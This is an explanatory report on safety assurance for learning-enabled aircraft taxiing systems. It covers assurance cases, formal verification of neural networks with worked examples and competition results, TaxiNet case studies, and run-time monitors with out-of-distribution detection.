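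Teams could pass assurance cases to one another. *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020) shows one that the Collins team built for the taxiing aircraft in its own tool and exported to AdvoCATE, the NASA group's software. For the second phase, the team planned a case about collision avoidance that would combine design-time and operational evidence. NASA's *New Tool for Developing Safety Assurance Cases* (2020) reports that companies in several industries had asked for AdvoCATE and that the group had briefed the US aviation and nuclear regulators on it, though these briefings did not amount to regulatory acceptance.

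None of these accounts gives the number of conditional items in a working case, so that number cannot be compared with the goals of 10, 100 and 1,000. Ellis, Wigness and Fiondella (2023), in *A Mapping of Assurance Techniques for Learning Enabled Autonomous Systems*, credit the program with advances in formal methods and run-time monitoring, but warn that the remaining gaps will stay unclear until developers work out how such methods fit into the wider engineering process. Dynamic cases were meant to end the separation between design-time and operational evidence, but *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025) describes the two as still often separate, which makes the arguments hard to maintain.

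### Putting a number on assurance

Colours are crude, and Asaadi and colleagues wanted a probability for their claim that the taxiing aircraft is within two metres of the runway centreline. The network's own estimate can't establish this because its accuracy is in doubt. They therefore built a separate statistical model, a dynamic Bayesian network, which represents how uncertain quantities depend on each other and change over time.

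The model divides the aircraft's true distance from the centreline into nine ranges and gives each a probability. It calculates these probabilities from the camera image, a flag for unusual images, the network's estimates and the aircraft's probable position a moment earlier. The confidence in the claim is the total probability of the seven ranges within two metres of the centreline. The model also forecasts about two seconds ahead, a period based on how long the aircraft would take to leave the runway after crossing the two-metre line.

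In one simulated run, the confidence was about 95 percent. The team treated the claim as false once the probability of being outside the line reached 30 percent. It based this threshold on the judgement of its industrial partner's engineers, who did not want the aircraft to stop too often. Assurance therefore depends heavily on where people set the threshold, since a claim with a 29 percent chance of being false would still count as assured. The line is well inside the runway's edge, though, so an aircraft that crosses it can still be on the runway. The software turned the result into a command to continue, slow down or stop.

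The simulator provided the aircraft's true position, so the team could check the model against it. The team took a network trained in clear weather and tested it under an overcast sky at 12:15. When the aircraft was outside the two-metre line, the network's estimate showed this only 1 percent of the time, while the model detected it 99 percent of the time. The model also raised false alarms in 20 percent of the cases where the aircraft was inside the line. In clear weather at 11:45, the network's estimate showed 20 percent of the violations and the model detected 80 percent.

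This is good evidence that a second model can catch a network's failures in unfamiliar conditions, at least in simulation. But the second model is also learned. It includes 280 decision trees, and the team built it from about 37,000 simulated images. Anyone who relies on its probability estimates needs assurance about the model too, and Asaadi and colleagues left most of that for later work.

In *Towards Quantification of Assurance for Learning-enabled Components*, the same team (Asaadi, Denney and Pai, 2023) also evaluated the network on its own, using a statistical technique called Gaussian process regression to estimate its likely error. An aircraft can drift past the two-metre line even when its network estimates its position perfectly, so a claim about the aircraft requires a model of the whole system.

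Denney and Pai later quantified practical drift, in which operators gradually relax safety measures because nothing has gone wrong. In their invented example, one safeguard disconnects the camera network when its position estimates become inaccurate. It worked in 24 of 32 tests, or 75 percent. To clear the runway faster, operators then let the network steer for longer before disconnecting it, and the safeguard met its original requirement in only 6 of the next 10 runs. Bayesian updating, which here amounts to adding up the counts, lowers the estimated success rate to (24 + 6) / (32 + 10), or 71 percent.

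The same runs suggest that the runway markings are obscured more often than expected. Together the two changes raise the modelled probability of running off a wet runway at dusk from 1.6 to 2.4 in 100,000, a ratio of 1.49. The ratio shows this increase, but the standard risk category stays at "low". If the operators also delay emergency braking, the probability rises to 24 in 100,000, which violates the safety target even if no aircraft has left the runway.

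This method usefully requires engineers to keep counting failures against the original requirement after operators relax it, because the relaxation would otherwise improve the record. The fall from 75 to 71 percent is only about half a standard deviation, so ten runs are weak evidence that the safeguard got worse. The team's prototype passes on only the averages, so the ratio of 1.49 comes without a margin of error, which Denney and Pai plan to add. They accept that people may reasonably distrust such numbers for rare events, and see ratios as a partial answer.

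### False precision and confirmation bias

Graydon and Holloway had already reviewed twelve methods of calculating confidence in an assurance argument. They found empirical assessments of only two, and for nine of the twelve they constructed examples with implausible results. One of the nine was an earlier method by Denney, Pai and Habli, in which an analyst rates each source of uncertainty from very low to very high confidence and the software takes weighted averages. Averaging is risky because a flawless proof that a program meets a wrong specification gives no reason for confidence, yet the average of the ratings for the proof and the specification comes out in the middle.

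Asaadi and colleagues conceded that earlier scores of this kind were hard to validate because they relied on subjective data. Their newer measure avoids part of this problem because it makes predictions about the aircraft, and anyone can check whether they are wrong. According to *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), supporters of Assurance 2.0, a stricter method for building assurance cases, instead assign conservative probabilities, and only after reviewers have judged the argument valid and sound. This should prevent a good score from hiding a flawed argument, provided the reviewers notice the flaws.

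People who set out to argue that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is, and may overlook evidence that it isn't. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) lists this confirmation bias among the objections of Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer and prominent critic of safety cases. The standard example is the Nimrod, a British military aircraft lost over Afghanistan in 2006. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the inquiry, wrote that its safety case "was riddled with errors. It missed the key dangers." In a speech, Haddon-Cave (2017) recalled that fuel leaks in the 1970s and 1980s had alarmed nobody, and that contractors later produced a large amount of paper to support the claim that the aircraft was safe.

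*Assurance 2.0* (2020) accepts that confirmation bias is a natural concern and proposes a documented search for defeaters, which are reasons an argument might fail. Engineers can also write a counter-case, an argument for the opposite conclusion. For the taxiing aircraft, they would make the strongest case they could that it will leave the pavement, perhaps because sunlight on wet concrete looks like a painted line. This should help, but probably less if the people writing the counter-case also want the aircraft approved. Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, cites research suggesting that it is extremely difficult or even impossible to produce a case free of the bias.

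Continual assurance offers another reply, since operational data can contradict a case whatever its authors hoped, but only on the conditions they wrote down. If they never considered that fuel could reach a hot pipe, it will not be monitored, and every item in the case will still appear satisfied. Monitoring can therefore correct overconfidence about known dangers, but it does much less to reveal overlooked ones, and overlooking dangers was the main failing of the Nimrod case.

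Accident records have not settled whether safety cases do more good than harm. Leveson wrote that some industries using them, such as offshore oil, had much higher accident rates. *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper* called this a "bold statement". The comparison proves little, because dangerous industries have more reason to adopt safety cases. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins consider the risk of confirmation bias credible but reject some other criticisms as based on false premises. They also note that very little research has evaluated whether safety cases work.

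## Formal verification of neural networks that steer vehicles

In the assurance case for the taxiing aircraft, the steering was supported by a proof, but the network that estimated the aircraft's position was supported only by its results on 5,000 test images. The goal of formal verification is to provide a proof for the network too. Formal verification means proving mathematically that a model of a system satisfies its specification for every input in a stated set, including inputs nobody has tried. Researchers have proved useful properties of some large networks, and of small networks joined to simple models of a vehicle. Verification is much harder when the input comes from a camera, because nobody can define the set of images a camera might produce.

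### Proving a property of a network

To verify a network on its own, engineers try to prove that every input in a set X produces an output in a safe set Y. X might contain every position up to ten metres left of the centreline, and Y every steering angle that turns the aircraft back to the right. A verification tool may prove the claim, find a counterexample (an input in X with an unsafe output) or stop without an answer. A tool is sound if it never reports a false claim as proved, and complete if it always proves or disproves the claim given enough time.

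A network with two units can illustrate why verification is difficult. Its input x is a number between 0 and 1, its units calculate h₁ = max(0, x) and h₂ = max(0, x − 0.5), and its output is y = h₁ − 2h₂. The task is to prove that y never exceeds 0.75.

The quickest method, interval bounds, computes the lowest and highest value of each unit separately. Here h₁ lies between 0 and 1, and h₂ between 0 and 0.5. The upper bound on y combines the highest h₁ with the lowest h₂, which gives 1, and the lower bound is 0 − 2 × 0.5 = −1. These bounds are correct but too loose to prove the claim, because the method treats the two units as independent. In fact h₁ reaches 1 only at x = 1, while h₂ is 0 only when x is 0.5 or less, so no input produces both values.

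Splitting the inputs at x = 0.5 solves the problem. Below that point h₂ is 0, so y = x, which rises from 0 to 0.5. Above it h₂ = x − 0.5, so y = x − 2(x − 0.5) = 1 − x, which falls from 0.5 back to 0. Because y is linear on each side, its extremes are at the ends, so the exact range is [0, 0.5] and the claim is true.

The tool didn't have to split on h₁ because x is never negative, so that unit always passes its input through. It needs to split only on undecided units, whose sums can be positive or negative within the input set. Each undecided unit can double the number of cases. A 300-unit collision-avoidance network that researchers often use as a test problem could produce up to 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Many of these are impossible, and good tools rule out others in bulk, but this growth is why scale is the main obstacle.

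Tighter bounds sometimes make the split unnecessary. For any slope α between 0 and 1, max(0, z) is at least αz. With α = ½, h₂ is at least ½(x − 0.5), so y is at most x − (x − 0.5) = 0.5, which completes the proof without cases. The choice of slope matters, since α = 0 and α = 1 both give only y ≤ 1. The tool α,β-CROWN adjusts the slopes automatically and splits units when the bounds are still too loose. It won the 2026 verification competition, according to Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*.

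### From one output to a whole run

Each steering command changes the aircraft's position, which changes the next image and therefore the next command. One safe command is thus not enough to keep the aircraft on the taxiway. For this closed loop of network and vehicle, the claim is that no permitted starting state can lead to an unsafe state. A state here is the aircraft's distance from the centreline and its heading.

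*Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (Katz, Corso and colleagues, 2021) describes the motion of a taxiing aircraft with two equations. In each time step Δt, the aircraft's distance p from the centreline changes by vΔt sin θ, where v is its speed and θ its heading. The heading changes by (v/L)Δt tan φ, where L is the distance between the front and back wheels and φ is the steering angle. The controller sets φ to −0.74p − 0.44θ, using the network's estimates of p and θ.

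The proof starts by dividing the possible states into small cells. For each cell, a verification tool finds the smallest and largest steering angles that the network could cause. The equations then give a range of next states, and the method marks every cell that overlaps this range. If the method never marks a cell beyond the runway's edge, the modelled aircraft is safe however long it taxis.

The method always rounds outwards. Suppose the aircraft moves at 5 metres a second, is between 2 and 2.2 metres from the centreline, and points away from it by 1 to 1.5 degrees. A second later it is between 2.09 and 2.33 metres away, and the method marks every cell this range touches, including parts of those cells that the aircraft cannot reach. The set of marked cells, called an over-approximation, can therefore make a safe aircraft look unsafe, but never the reverse. If the set includes an unsafe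 cell, the result is inconclusive, though using finer cells may resolve it.

### Tools that prove and tools that search

NNV, a reachability tool from Vanderbilt University, takes the whole set of possible inputs and calculates, layer by layer, the set of possible outputs. *NNV* (Johnson, 2020) describes an exact mode and an over-approximate one. In exact mode, the tool splits the set at undecided units, which gives a definite answer but can take a very long time. In over-approximate mode, it encloses the possible outputs in a larger set. The result proves safety if this larger set lies entirely within the safe set, and is inconclusive otherwise. If the vehicle's equations are nonlinear, as those of the taxiing aircraft are, NNV can only over-approximate the closed loop. *NNV3* (2026) introduces a version that extends the tool to video and to the fairness of decisions.

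Verisig, from the University of Pennsylvania, is for networks whose units use the sigmoid, a smooth S-shaped curve, in place of max(0, z). The sigmoid has no corner at which to split it into linear pieces. *Verisig* (Ivanov and Weimer, 2018) uses the fact that the sigmoid σ satisfies the differential equation dσ/dz = σ(1 − σ) to rewrite the network in the same mathematical form as the vehicle's motion. Existing reachability tools can then analyse both as one system. These tools generally over-approximate the states the system can reach, so Verisig also produces bounds, which prove safety if they contain no unsafe states.

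A solver treats the network as a set of equations, adds the condition that the output is unsafe, and looks for an input that satisfies everything. For the two-unit network, the unsafe condition is y > 0.75. If x is at most 0.5, y equals x, so y cannot be above 0.75. If x is at least 0.5, y equals 1 − x, so x would have to be below 0.25, which is also impossible. This proves that no unsafe input exists. Marabou, from Stanford University and its partners, began as a new version of an earlier solver of this kind, Reluplex, according to *Marabou 2.0* (2024). A solver can prove a property or return a counterexample, but it faces the same doubling of cases.

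VerifAI, from the University of California, Berkeley, only searches for failures, an approach called falsification. Dreossi, Fremont and colleagues (2019) describe it in *VERIFAI* as simulation guided by formal models and specifications. An engineer specifies the conditions to vary, such as the weather, and the software runs repeated simulations. It scores each run by how close the run came to violating the specification, and it can use these scores to choose the next conditions. Any failure it finds is real, at least in the simulator. If it finds none, failures may still exist, because it has tried only a finite number of conditions. The advantage is that the software doesn't need to analyze the network's internals, so the network's size hardly matters.

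DARPA's support is clearest for VerifAI, which the agency named in 2020 as the work of an Assured Autonomy team. Vanderbilt and Pennsylvania also had teams in the program, so it probably supported NNV and Verisig, although DARPA's 2020 account mentions neither tool. That account doesn't mention Marabou or Stanford either, so Marabou is better treated as a leading example of a solver than as a confirmed product of the program. The program intended its tools to be publicly available for commercial and military use, according to its *Assured Autonomy Tools Portal*, and the developers of NNV and VerifAI have put both online.

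Galois, a software company in the program, planned to change the networks instead. Its page *Assured Learning* proposes training networks in a way that would make them provably correct and testing them with inputs chosen to cover as much of their behaviour as possible. The page reports no results.

### Three studies of the taxiing network

TaxiNet, the neural network in Boeing's experimental taxiing system, estimates an aircraft's position and heading from images taken by a camera on the right wing. A hand-written controller turns these estimates into steering. *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (Fremont, Chiu et al., 2020), which Assured Autonomy partly funded, describes a search for the system's failures using VerifAI. *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal et al., 2023) calculates the probability that the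 system fails. Katz and colleagues wrote a proof about a much smaller network for the same task, with funding from NASA and the National Science Foundation.

| | Katz and colleagues | Păsăreanu and colleagues | Fremont and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network | Small controller for 8 × 16 grey images | TaxiNet, 24 layers, 360 × 200 colour images | First version of TaxiNet (size not given), then retrained versions |
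| In place of the camera | A second network that generates images | Error rates measured on 11,108 images | A flight simulator |
| Property | Stays within 10 m of the runway's centre and moves towards it | Stays within 8 m of the centreline, with a heading within 35° of it | Gets within 1.5 m of the centreline in 10 s and stays there |
| Method | Reachability over 16,384 cells | Probabilistic model checking | Falsification |
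| Run time | Not given | Under 0.1 s for a probability over 30 steps | About 4,000 runs of 30 s of simulated time |
| Result | Proof for most starting states on the runway | A failure probability, with confidence intervals for 4 steps only | 55.2% of runs met the property, and 86% after retraining |

Katz and colleagues trained their image generator on 10,000 simulated pictures from a 200-metre stretch of one runway. The generator takes the aircraft's distance and heading, plus two numbers that vary the picture in other ways, such as how visible the centreline dashes are. The team joined the generator to the control network, which made the proof possible because the combined network has four inputs instead of the 128 pixels of an image. The team split distance and heading into 128 ranges each. Splitting each of the 128 pixels the same way would have produced about 10²⁷⁰ cells.

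If the modelled aircraft starts anywhere on the runway with its heading within 10 degrees of the centreline, it stays on the runway, reaches a small region near the centre within 16 seconds and remains there. The result is inconclusive for an aircraft that starts near the edge and points outwards at a larger angle, which probably has no time to turn. The result for smaller angles is a proof about a closed loop containing a network, which simulations alone could not provide, but it needed big simplifications. *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (2024) lists two: colour images with 216,000 numbers each were reduced to 128 grey pixels, and the original generator was replaced by a smaller network that imitates it.

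Păsăreanu and colleagues kept the full-size network but did not analyse its weights. They divided the aircraft's distance from the centreline into five ranges and its heading into three, and used Boeing's images to count how often the network's estimate fell into each range. They replaced both the camera and the network with a table of these frequencies, and the program PRISM calculated the exact chance of failure for the resulting model.

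The first two steps can be worked out by hand from the published frequencies. When the aircraft is on the centreline, the network classifies its position correctly 84 percent of the time. When the aircraft points straight ahead, the network classifies it as pointing left 30 percent of the time. If both happen at once, the controller turns right. Other combinations of errors have the same effect, and the total chance of an unnecessary right turn is 26.6 percent. The aircraft is then right of the centreline and pointing right. New errors have a 3.7 percent chance of making it turn right again, which takes the heading past 35 degrees. So about 1 percent of runs fail within two steps of a perfect start.

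This figure is probably too pessimistic about the real aircraft, which changes its heading gradually, while every turn in the model moves it by a whole heading range. The model is more useful for comparing designs. The team added a check that rejects images the network is likely to get wrong. About 82 percent of the images passed, and on those the network picked the right heading range 76 percent of the time, up from 70 percent. This improvement reduced the chance of failure in the model.

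The frequencies are also estimates from a sample, so the team calculated confidence intervals for the failure probability. The program that calculated them could not get beyond four steps in two hours. For longer runs, the method gives a single probability with no margin of error.

Fremont and colleagues varied the aircraft's starting position and heading, the clouds, the rain and the time of day. The aircraft missed the 1.5-metre target in almost half of the runs and left the runway completely in 9.1 percent of them. The network did badly in the dim light of early morning, and it failed where a second runway crossed the first and interrupted the painted lines. Its performance also fluctuated on clear afternoons, when the aircraft's own shadow moved across the picture. The fluctuations disappeared when the team turned shadows off in the simulator. When the team gave the controller the true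 position instead of the network's estimates, the failing runs all met the specification, so the network had caused all of these failures.

Retraining on images from a wide range of conditions raised the success rate to 82 percent. A training set with extra images from the crossing and the start of the runway raised it to 86 percent, with 0.5 percent of runs leaving the runway, but the version trained on it did worse than the others on the rest of the runway. When the team continued training the 82 percent version with added pictures of the crossing, its success rate fell to 73 percent. Fremont and colleagues concluded that a 14 percent failure rate was not good enough for a safety-critical system, though TaxiNet was a prototype that Boeing did not intend to deploy.

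The search found problems that the proof could not have revealed. Katz and colleagues trained their generator on only one short stretch of runway and left other weather and times of day for future work, so it did not learn to produce images of early mornings or moving afternoon shadows. The search covered a much wider range of images than the proof, but only the proof rules out failures within its range.

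### Deciding which images are runways

The main objection to proofs about camera-based networks is that no specification defines which arrays of pixels are pictures of a real runway. Katz and colleagues acknowledge that stating the set of inputs would require such a definition. Nearly all possible arrays, even of 128 grey pixels, are meaningless noise, for which there is no right answer. A proof therefore cannot cover every array, and its coverage depends on who chose the arrays and how.

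For some sensors, engineers can write an exact formula relating a vehicle's position to the sensor's reading. Katz and colleagues point out that complicated real scenes often have no such formula. Another option is to take a real photograph and prove that small changes to its pixels cannot alter the network's output much. The set of slightly altered images is easy to define, and most verification research has dealt with it. However, it leaves out images with skid marks or different lighting, in which many pixels change by a lot.

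A more ambitious approach uses an image generator, which can learn such changes from examples but may not be able to produce every image the camera could capture. The Katz team measured this by finding, for every training image, the closest image the generator could make. Most of the matches were good, and the worst one had the runway's edge line at a slightly wrong angle. But the comparison used images from the generator's own training set, so it could not reveal conditions missing from that set.

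The generator has four inputs, so its images form a four-dimensional surface in a 128-dimensional space, and a real image will almost never lie exactly on that surface. The proof therefore covers hardly any real images, only images very similar to them, and a network can react differently to two similar images. Katz and colleagues suggested that future work combine the generator with small pixel changes, so that the proof would also cover images near the surface, but this would bring back many of the dimensions that the generator had removed.

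Păsăreanu and colleagues do not need to define the images, because their approach uses only how often the network is wrong. They state their assumptions that the measured images are a fair sample of what the aircraft will meet and that conditions will not change. Their model also draws new errors at every step based only on the aircraft's position and heading, although a shadow that causes an error at one step will probably still be there at the next.

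This matters a great deal when it takes several errors in a row to cause a failure. In an invented example, the network is wrong half the time in the dark and 2 percent of the time in daylight, and one run in six takes place in the dark. Its average error rate is 10 percent. A model that treats errors as independent at this rate gives a 0.1 percent chance of three errors in a row. But the chance in a dark run is 12.5 percent, so the chance over all runs is about 2 percent, roughly 20 times the model's estimate.

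*Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) addresses this by dividing Boeing's images into bright and dark ones and building a separate table of error rates for each. That deals with lighting, but an engineer still has to think of each condition that needs its own table and collect enough images of it.

A flight simulator also models the camera, so a search that uses one will miss anything the simulator draws badly or leaves out. This matters less for a search than for a proof, because a search isn't meant to cover everything, and an engineer can check any failure it finds against real photographs. A proof shows that the aircraft stays on the runway only on the condition that every image the camera produces is one this generator can draw. The evidence for that condition still comes from a sample of images, as it did before anyone attempted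 a proof.

### How far the tools scale

Researchers have compared verification tools in a yearly competition since 2020. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports 8 teams and 16 sets of problems in the main track. The next year's competition had 13 tools and 24 sets, with 3,373 problems and an average time limit of just over two minutes per problem. α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 problems (94 percent), with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. NNV solved 59 percent and came fifth.

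The tools are somewhat less capable than these percentages suggest. Almost a third of the problems concern small text classifiers with 30 inputs and about 4,000 parameters (weights and constants). A basic tool that one of the organisers entered as a baseline solved 46 percent of all the problems. The largest network has 138 million parameters and takes 150,528 numbers as input, but only 18 problems use it, so the overall score is a poor measure of how well the tools handle networks of that size.

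The program's final goal was to handle 100 state dimensions and four to six learned components. The number of state dimensions is not directly comparable to the 150,528 numbers in an image input. In the problems for the largest network, the task is to determine whether slight changes to one particular picture, sometimes to a single pixel, can alter the label. A proof about a state dimension, such as speed, has to cover its whole operating range over many steps of motion.

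The competition's control problems are a fairer comparison. One set requires proofs that hold everywhere in a bounded state space, for tasks with two to six state dimensions. Another concerns the stability of a small modelled drone with six state dimensions. The taxiing network of Katz and colleagues, joined to its generator, is now also a competition problem, with four inputs and 203,000 parameters. All of these problems have far fewer than 100 dimensions, and fewer than the program's first-phase goal of 20. Participants vote on which problems to include and have reason to prefer ones they can attempt, so the problems don't show the limit of any tool. Still, they suggest that general-purpose tools could not verify closed loops with 100 dimensions, and probably still can't. The three taxiing studies each had one learned component in the vehicle, which matches only the first-phase goal of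 one or two.

A proof is also only as reliable as the software that produced it. Ladner and colleagues counted 94 answers from the fourth-placed tool that were wrong or lacked the required counterexample, and one from the winner. The runner-up, Vibecheck, had none and solved 3,108 problems. Its developers built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming agent. To catch false proofs, the competition includes problems with hidden counterexamples, but these tests only sample a tool's behaviour. The organisers eventually want to require tools to output proofs that a separate program can check.

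## Run-time monitors, fallback and the vehicle demonstrations

Run-time assurance lets engineers use a network without proving anything about it. They surround the network with simpler software that takes control before the vehicle becomes unsafe, and verify only that software. The idea is older than DARPA's program. *Building Safer Collectives of Autonomous Robots with Secure Runtime Assurance* (2024), from TII, a research institute in Abu Dhabi, credits the term to Lee and colleagues in 1999, and a framework for controlling complex software through simplicity to Sha in 2001. The Assured Autonomy teams applied the idea to a taxiing aircraft and later to one that had to avoid another aircraft in flight.

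### Safety around an unverified controller

The learned controller outputs a command, such as a steering angle, and a monitor checks whether the vehicle would still be safe after carrying it out. If so, a switch passes the command to the vehicle. Otherwise, the switch activates a simpler fallback behaviour that engineers have already verified. For a taxiing aircraft, the fallback can be to brake and stop.

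With the right monitor and fallback, the vehicle stays within stated limits whatever the learned controller does. The proof uses a recovery set, which contains the states from which the fallback is sure to keep the vehicle safe. Suppose the vehicle starts in this set, and the monitor accepts a command only if the vehicle is sure to remain in the set until the next check. Then whenever the monitor rejects a command, the vehicle is still in the set and the fallback can safely take over. The proof doesn't depend on how the learned controller calculates its commands, so it holds even if they are random.

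An example with invented numbers shows what the monitor must allow for. The aircraft must stay within 10 metres of the centreline. It taxis at up to 5 metres a second and brakes at 2 metres per second squared, so it stops within 5² / (2 × 2) = 6.25 metres. The monitor checks the position ten times a second, with an error of up to 1 metre. In the worst case, the network turns the aircraft straight towards the edge just after a check. The aircraft then travels 0.5 metres before the next check and 6.25 metres while braking, and it may have started 1 metre further out than the monitor estimated. These distances total 7.75 metres, so the fallback has to start whenever the estimated distance from the centreline exceeds 10 − 7.75 = 2.25 metres.

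At half the speed the total is 2.8 metres, and the fallback does not need to engage until the estimate reaches 7.2 metres. If the monitor's error were 3 metres, the limit at full speed would fall to 0.25 metres and the aircraft would stop constantly. If a wet surface halved the braking, the aircraft would need 12.5 metres to stop, and no limit would be safe at full speed.

The monitor may raise false alarms, but it must never miss a dangerous state, so it needs measurements that don't come from the network. The fallback has to work from every state in the recovery set without relying on the network. The network must be able to affect the vehicle only through the switch. It must not, for example, be able to overload the computer that runs the monitor.

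Cofer, who led the Collins Aerospace team, asked in 2020 whether engineers can define a monitor and a backup that are easier to verify than the network. They probably can for "stay on the pavement", because the monitor needs only a GPS position to check it. To check "do not hit a fuel truck", the monitor has to detect the truck, which is the kind of task engineers wanted a network for.

The guarantee doesn't cover completing the mission. If a controller produced random commands, it would trigger the fallback almost at once, and the aircraft would stop safely on the taxiway and stay there for the rest of the run.

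Stopping is also not a safe fallback for an aircraft in flight. *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (2023) proposes a controller that always keeps a second plan ready, which takes the vehicle to a recovery set, a set of states where it can remain safe. In one simulation, a small quadrotor drone abandons its landing and flies into open space when its perception fails. The simulation used a perfect monitor, so it tested the fallback but not the detection of failures.

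Software can also correct single commands without handing over control. *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies this method, called shielding, to a model of Boeing's taxiing task. The software calculates in advance which of three actions (turn 5 degrees left, turn 5 degrees right or do nothing) are safe in each state. The aircraft must stay within 0.8 metres of the centreline and within 20 degrees of its direction, with zero accepted risk of a violation over an unlimited time. The rules fit into compact decision trees that an engineer can read. They use the aircraft's heading and distance from the centreline, so they are only as reliable as those measurements.

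US fighter aircraft already use run-time assurance, with a human pilot in place of the learned controller. If the aircraft is about to fly into the ground, software takes over and pulls it up. NASA dates its introduction to 2014–15 on the F-16 and late 2019 on the F-35, and credited it with saving nine lives by then. According to *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023), the software acts only after a pilot would have pulled up, so it interferes little with the mission. This is good evidence that the arrangement works in service, but avoiding the ground is an unusually convenient property to monitor because the ground doesn't move.

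The same work calls run-time assurance the most likely near-term route to certifying advanced controllers. An industry standard for drones, ASTM F3269, already recommends it. According to Cofer, the approach may also let developers keep updating the learned part without having the whole vehicle certified again, if regulators accept the monitor and the architecture.

### Monitoring the taxiing aircraft

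A monitor can check the network's inputs, its internal activity, its outputs or the state of the vehicle. For Boeing's taxiing aircraft, the Collins team relied mainly on the vehicle's state and estimated the distance from the centreline in three ways without using the network. Its preferred monitor added up velocity readings from GPS. Another detected the painted line with conventional image processing, and the software could use that result to correct the GPS position.

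The third monitor added up acceleration measurements, and the team used it only when the other two were unavailable. Its errors grow quickly. For example, a constant error of 0.01 metres per second squared becomes a position error of 2 metres after 20 seconds. The system therefore started this monitor from the best available GPS or image estimate and continually selected the monitor with the highest confidence.

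These monitors can be cruder than the network, which has to steer, because they only have to show whether the aircraft could get too close to the edge. The software predicts where the aircraft would come to a stop and issues one of three commands: normal, slow or halt. Slowing down shortens the stopping distance and gives the monitors time to produce more certain estimates, which avoids some unnecessary stops on the runway. A separate check of whether the camera images resemble the training data helps determine when the aircraft can resume normal taxiing.

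The team used formal specifications to generate the software that selects the monitor and issues the commands, along with a proof that the software meets those specifications. To test the system, the team deliberately used badly trained networks. One was trained only on morning images and had to steer at 4 p.m., and another was trained only on afternoon images and had to steer at noon. The monitor intervened and kept the aircraft safe in both cases. These tests show that the system can catch a bad network, but Cofer did not report the number of runs or the rate of missed or unnecessary interventions.

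### Detecting unfamiliar images

If no independent sensor can check the network's answer, the monitor has to estimate from the images alone whether the network is likely to be right. To do this, Vanderbilt University's team used conformal anomaly detection, a statistical test of whether a new image is unusually different from familiar ones. *Real-time Out-of-distribution Detection in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* (Cai and Koutsoukos, 2020) describes a version fast enough to run alongside a vehicle's network.

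The method first needs a score for how unfamiliar an image is. One option is to train a network to compress and reconstruct images. It reconstructs familiar images well and unfamiliar ones badly, so the reconstruction error can serve as the score. Engineers keep n familiar images out of the training data as a calibration set and calculate the score of each.

When a new image arrives, the software counts how many calibration scores are at least as high as its score. The standard formula for the p-value is

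p = (1 + number of calibration scores at least as high) / (n + 1).

If 4 of 999 calibration images score at least as high as the new image, p is (4 + 1)/(999 + 1), or 0.005. A small p-value means few calibration images are as strange as the new one. The monitor raises an alarm if p is at or below a chosen threshold, such as 0.01.

The threshold limits the rate of false alarms because, if the new image comes from the same source as the calibration images, its score is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the ranking. The image therefore has a 1 percent chance of being among the ten strangest. This holds for any way of scoring images, even a poor one.

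Cai and Koutsoukos divide the count by n, without adding one to each as the standard formula does. The difference is negligible with 999 calibration images but matters with few. With ten, their p-value is zero whenever the new image is the strangest of the eleven. This happens by chance 9 percent of the time, so a 5 percent threshold would produce too many false alarms. The standard p-value cannot go below 1/11, so it would never raise an alarm at that threshold.

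The limit on false alarms depends on exchangeability, which means that the calibration images and the new ones would be equally probable in any order. Images taken at dusk are not exchangeable with calibration images taken on clear mornings. The monitor is supposed to detect this kind of change, so an alarm is useful if the network does badly at dusk. But the monitor is just as likely to react to a harmless change, such as fresh paint on a hangar, if it makes the images look equally unusual.

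The limit also applies on average over possible calibration sets. With 999 calibration images and a 1 percent threshold, the actual rate for a particular set is typically between about 0.7 and 1.3 percent.

The method puts no limit on missed detections. A monitor that raised an alarm at random in 1 percent of frames would satisfy the same bound on false alarms. The score alone determines whether the monitor detects anything useful, and only tests on unfamiliar images can show whether it does.

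### Pooling several frames

With a camera that takes 10 frames a second, a monitor with a false-alarm rate of 1 percent per frame would raise a false alarm every ten seconds on average. If the alarms were independent, an aircraft would have only a 0.24 percent chance of completing a one-minute taxi run without one. Reducing the rate to one an hour would require a p-value threshold of 1 in 36,000, which the monitor can't reach with fewer than 35,999 calibration images.

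Cai and Koutsoukos instead combine the p-values of several frames. The software computes b × p^(b − 1) for each frame, where b is a number between 0 and 1, and multiplies the results together. With b = ½, the factor is 1/(2√p), so a frame with p = 0.01 multiplies the product by 5 and a frame with p = 0.5 multiplies it by 0.71. Three frames in a row at 0.01 bring the product to 125, while one frame at 0.01 followed by five at 0.5 leaves it below 1. The published method averages the product over all values of b, so nobody has to choose one.

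This running total is called a martingale. If the p-values are independent and evenly spread between 0 and 1, its expected value stays at 1, and the chance that it ever reaches 100 is at most 1 percent. This limit covers the whole run, so it is a much stronger guarantee than 1 percent per frame.

Successive frames from a moving vehicle are not independent, so an ordinary but slightly odd scene gives ten odd frames in a row. Koutsoukos, in *Assurance Monitoring in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, acknowledges that the total would keep growing even on familiar images. He therefore counts only a short window of recent frames, assuming that these frames differ mainly by random noise.

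Another version generates several reconstructions of each image and pools their p-values. It then keeps a running sum that raises an alarm only if the evidence stays high over time. The reconstructions all come from one image, so pooling them seems to do little to rule out a chance oddity in that image. Pooling probably makes the monitor much more usable, but engineers tune the alarm threshold on data, so the false-alarm rate is largely measured rather than proved.

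Cai and Koutsoukos tested their monitors on a simulated car that brakes automatically for an obstacle. They trained the network that estimated the distance to the obstacle on 8,160 images with little or no rain, then made the simulated rain heavier. The monitors raised very few false alarms and detected the change in less than a second. The car started about 100 metres from the obstacle at 90 to 100 kilometres an hour, so a one-second delay would use up at least a quarter of that distance.

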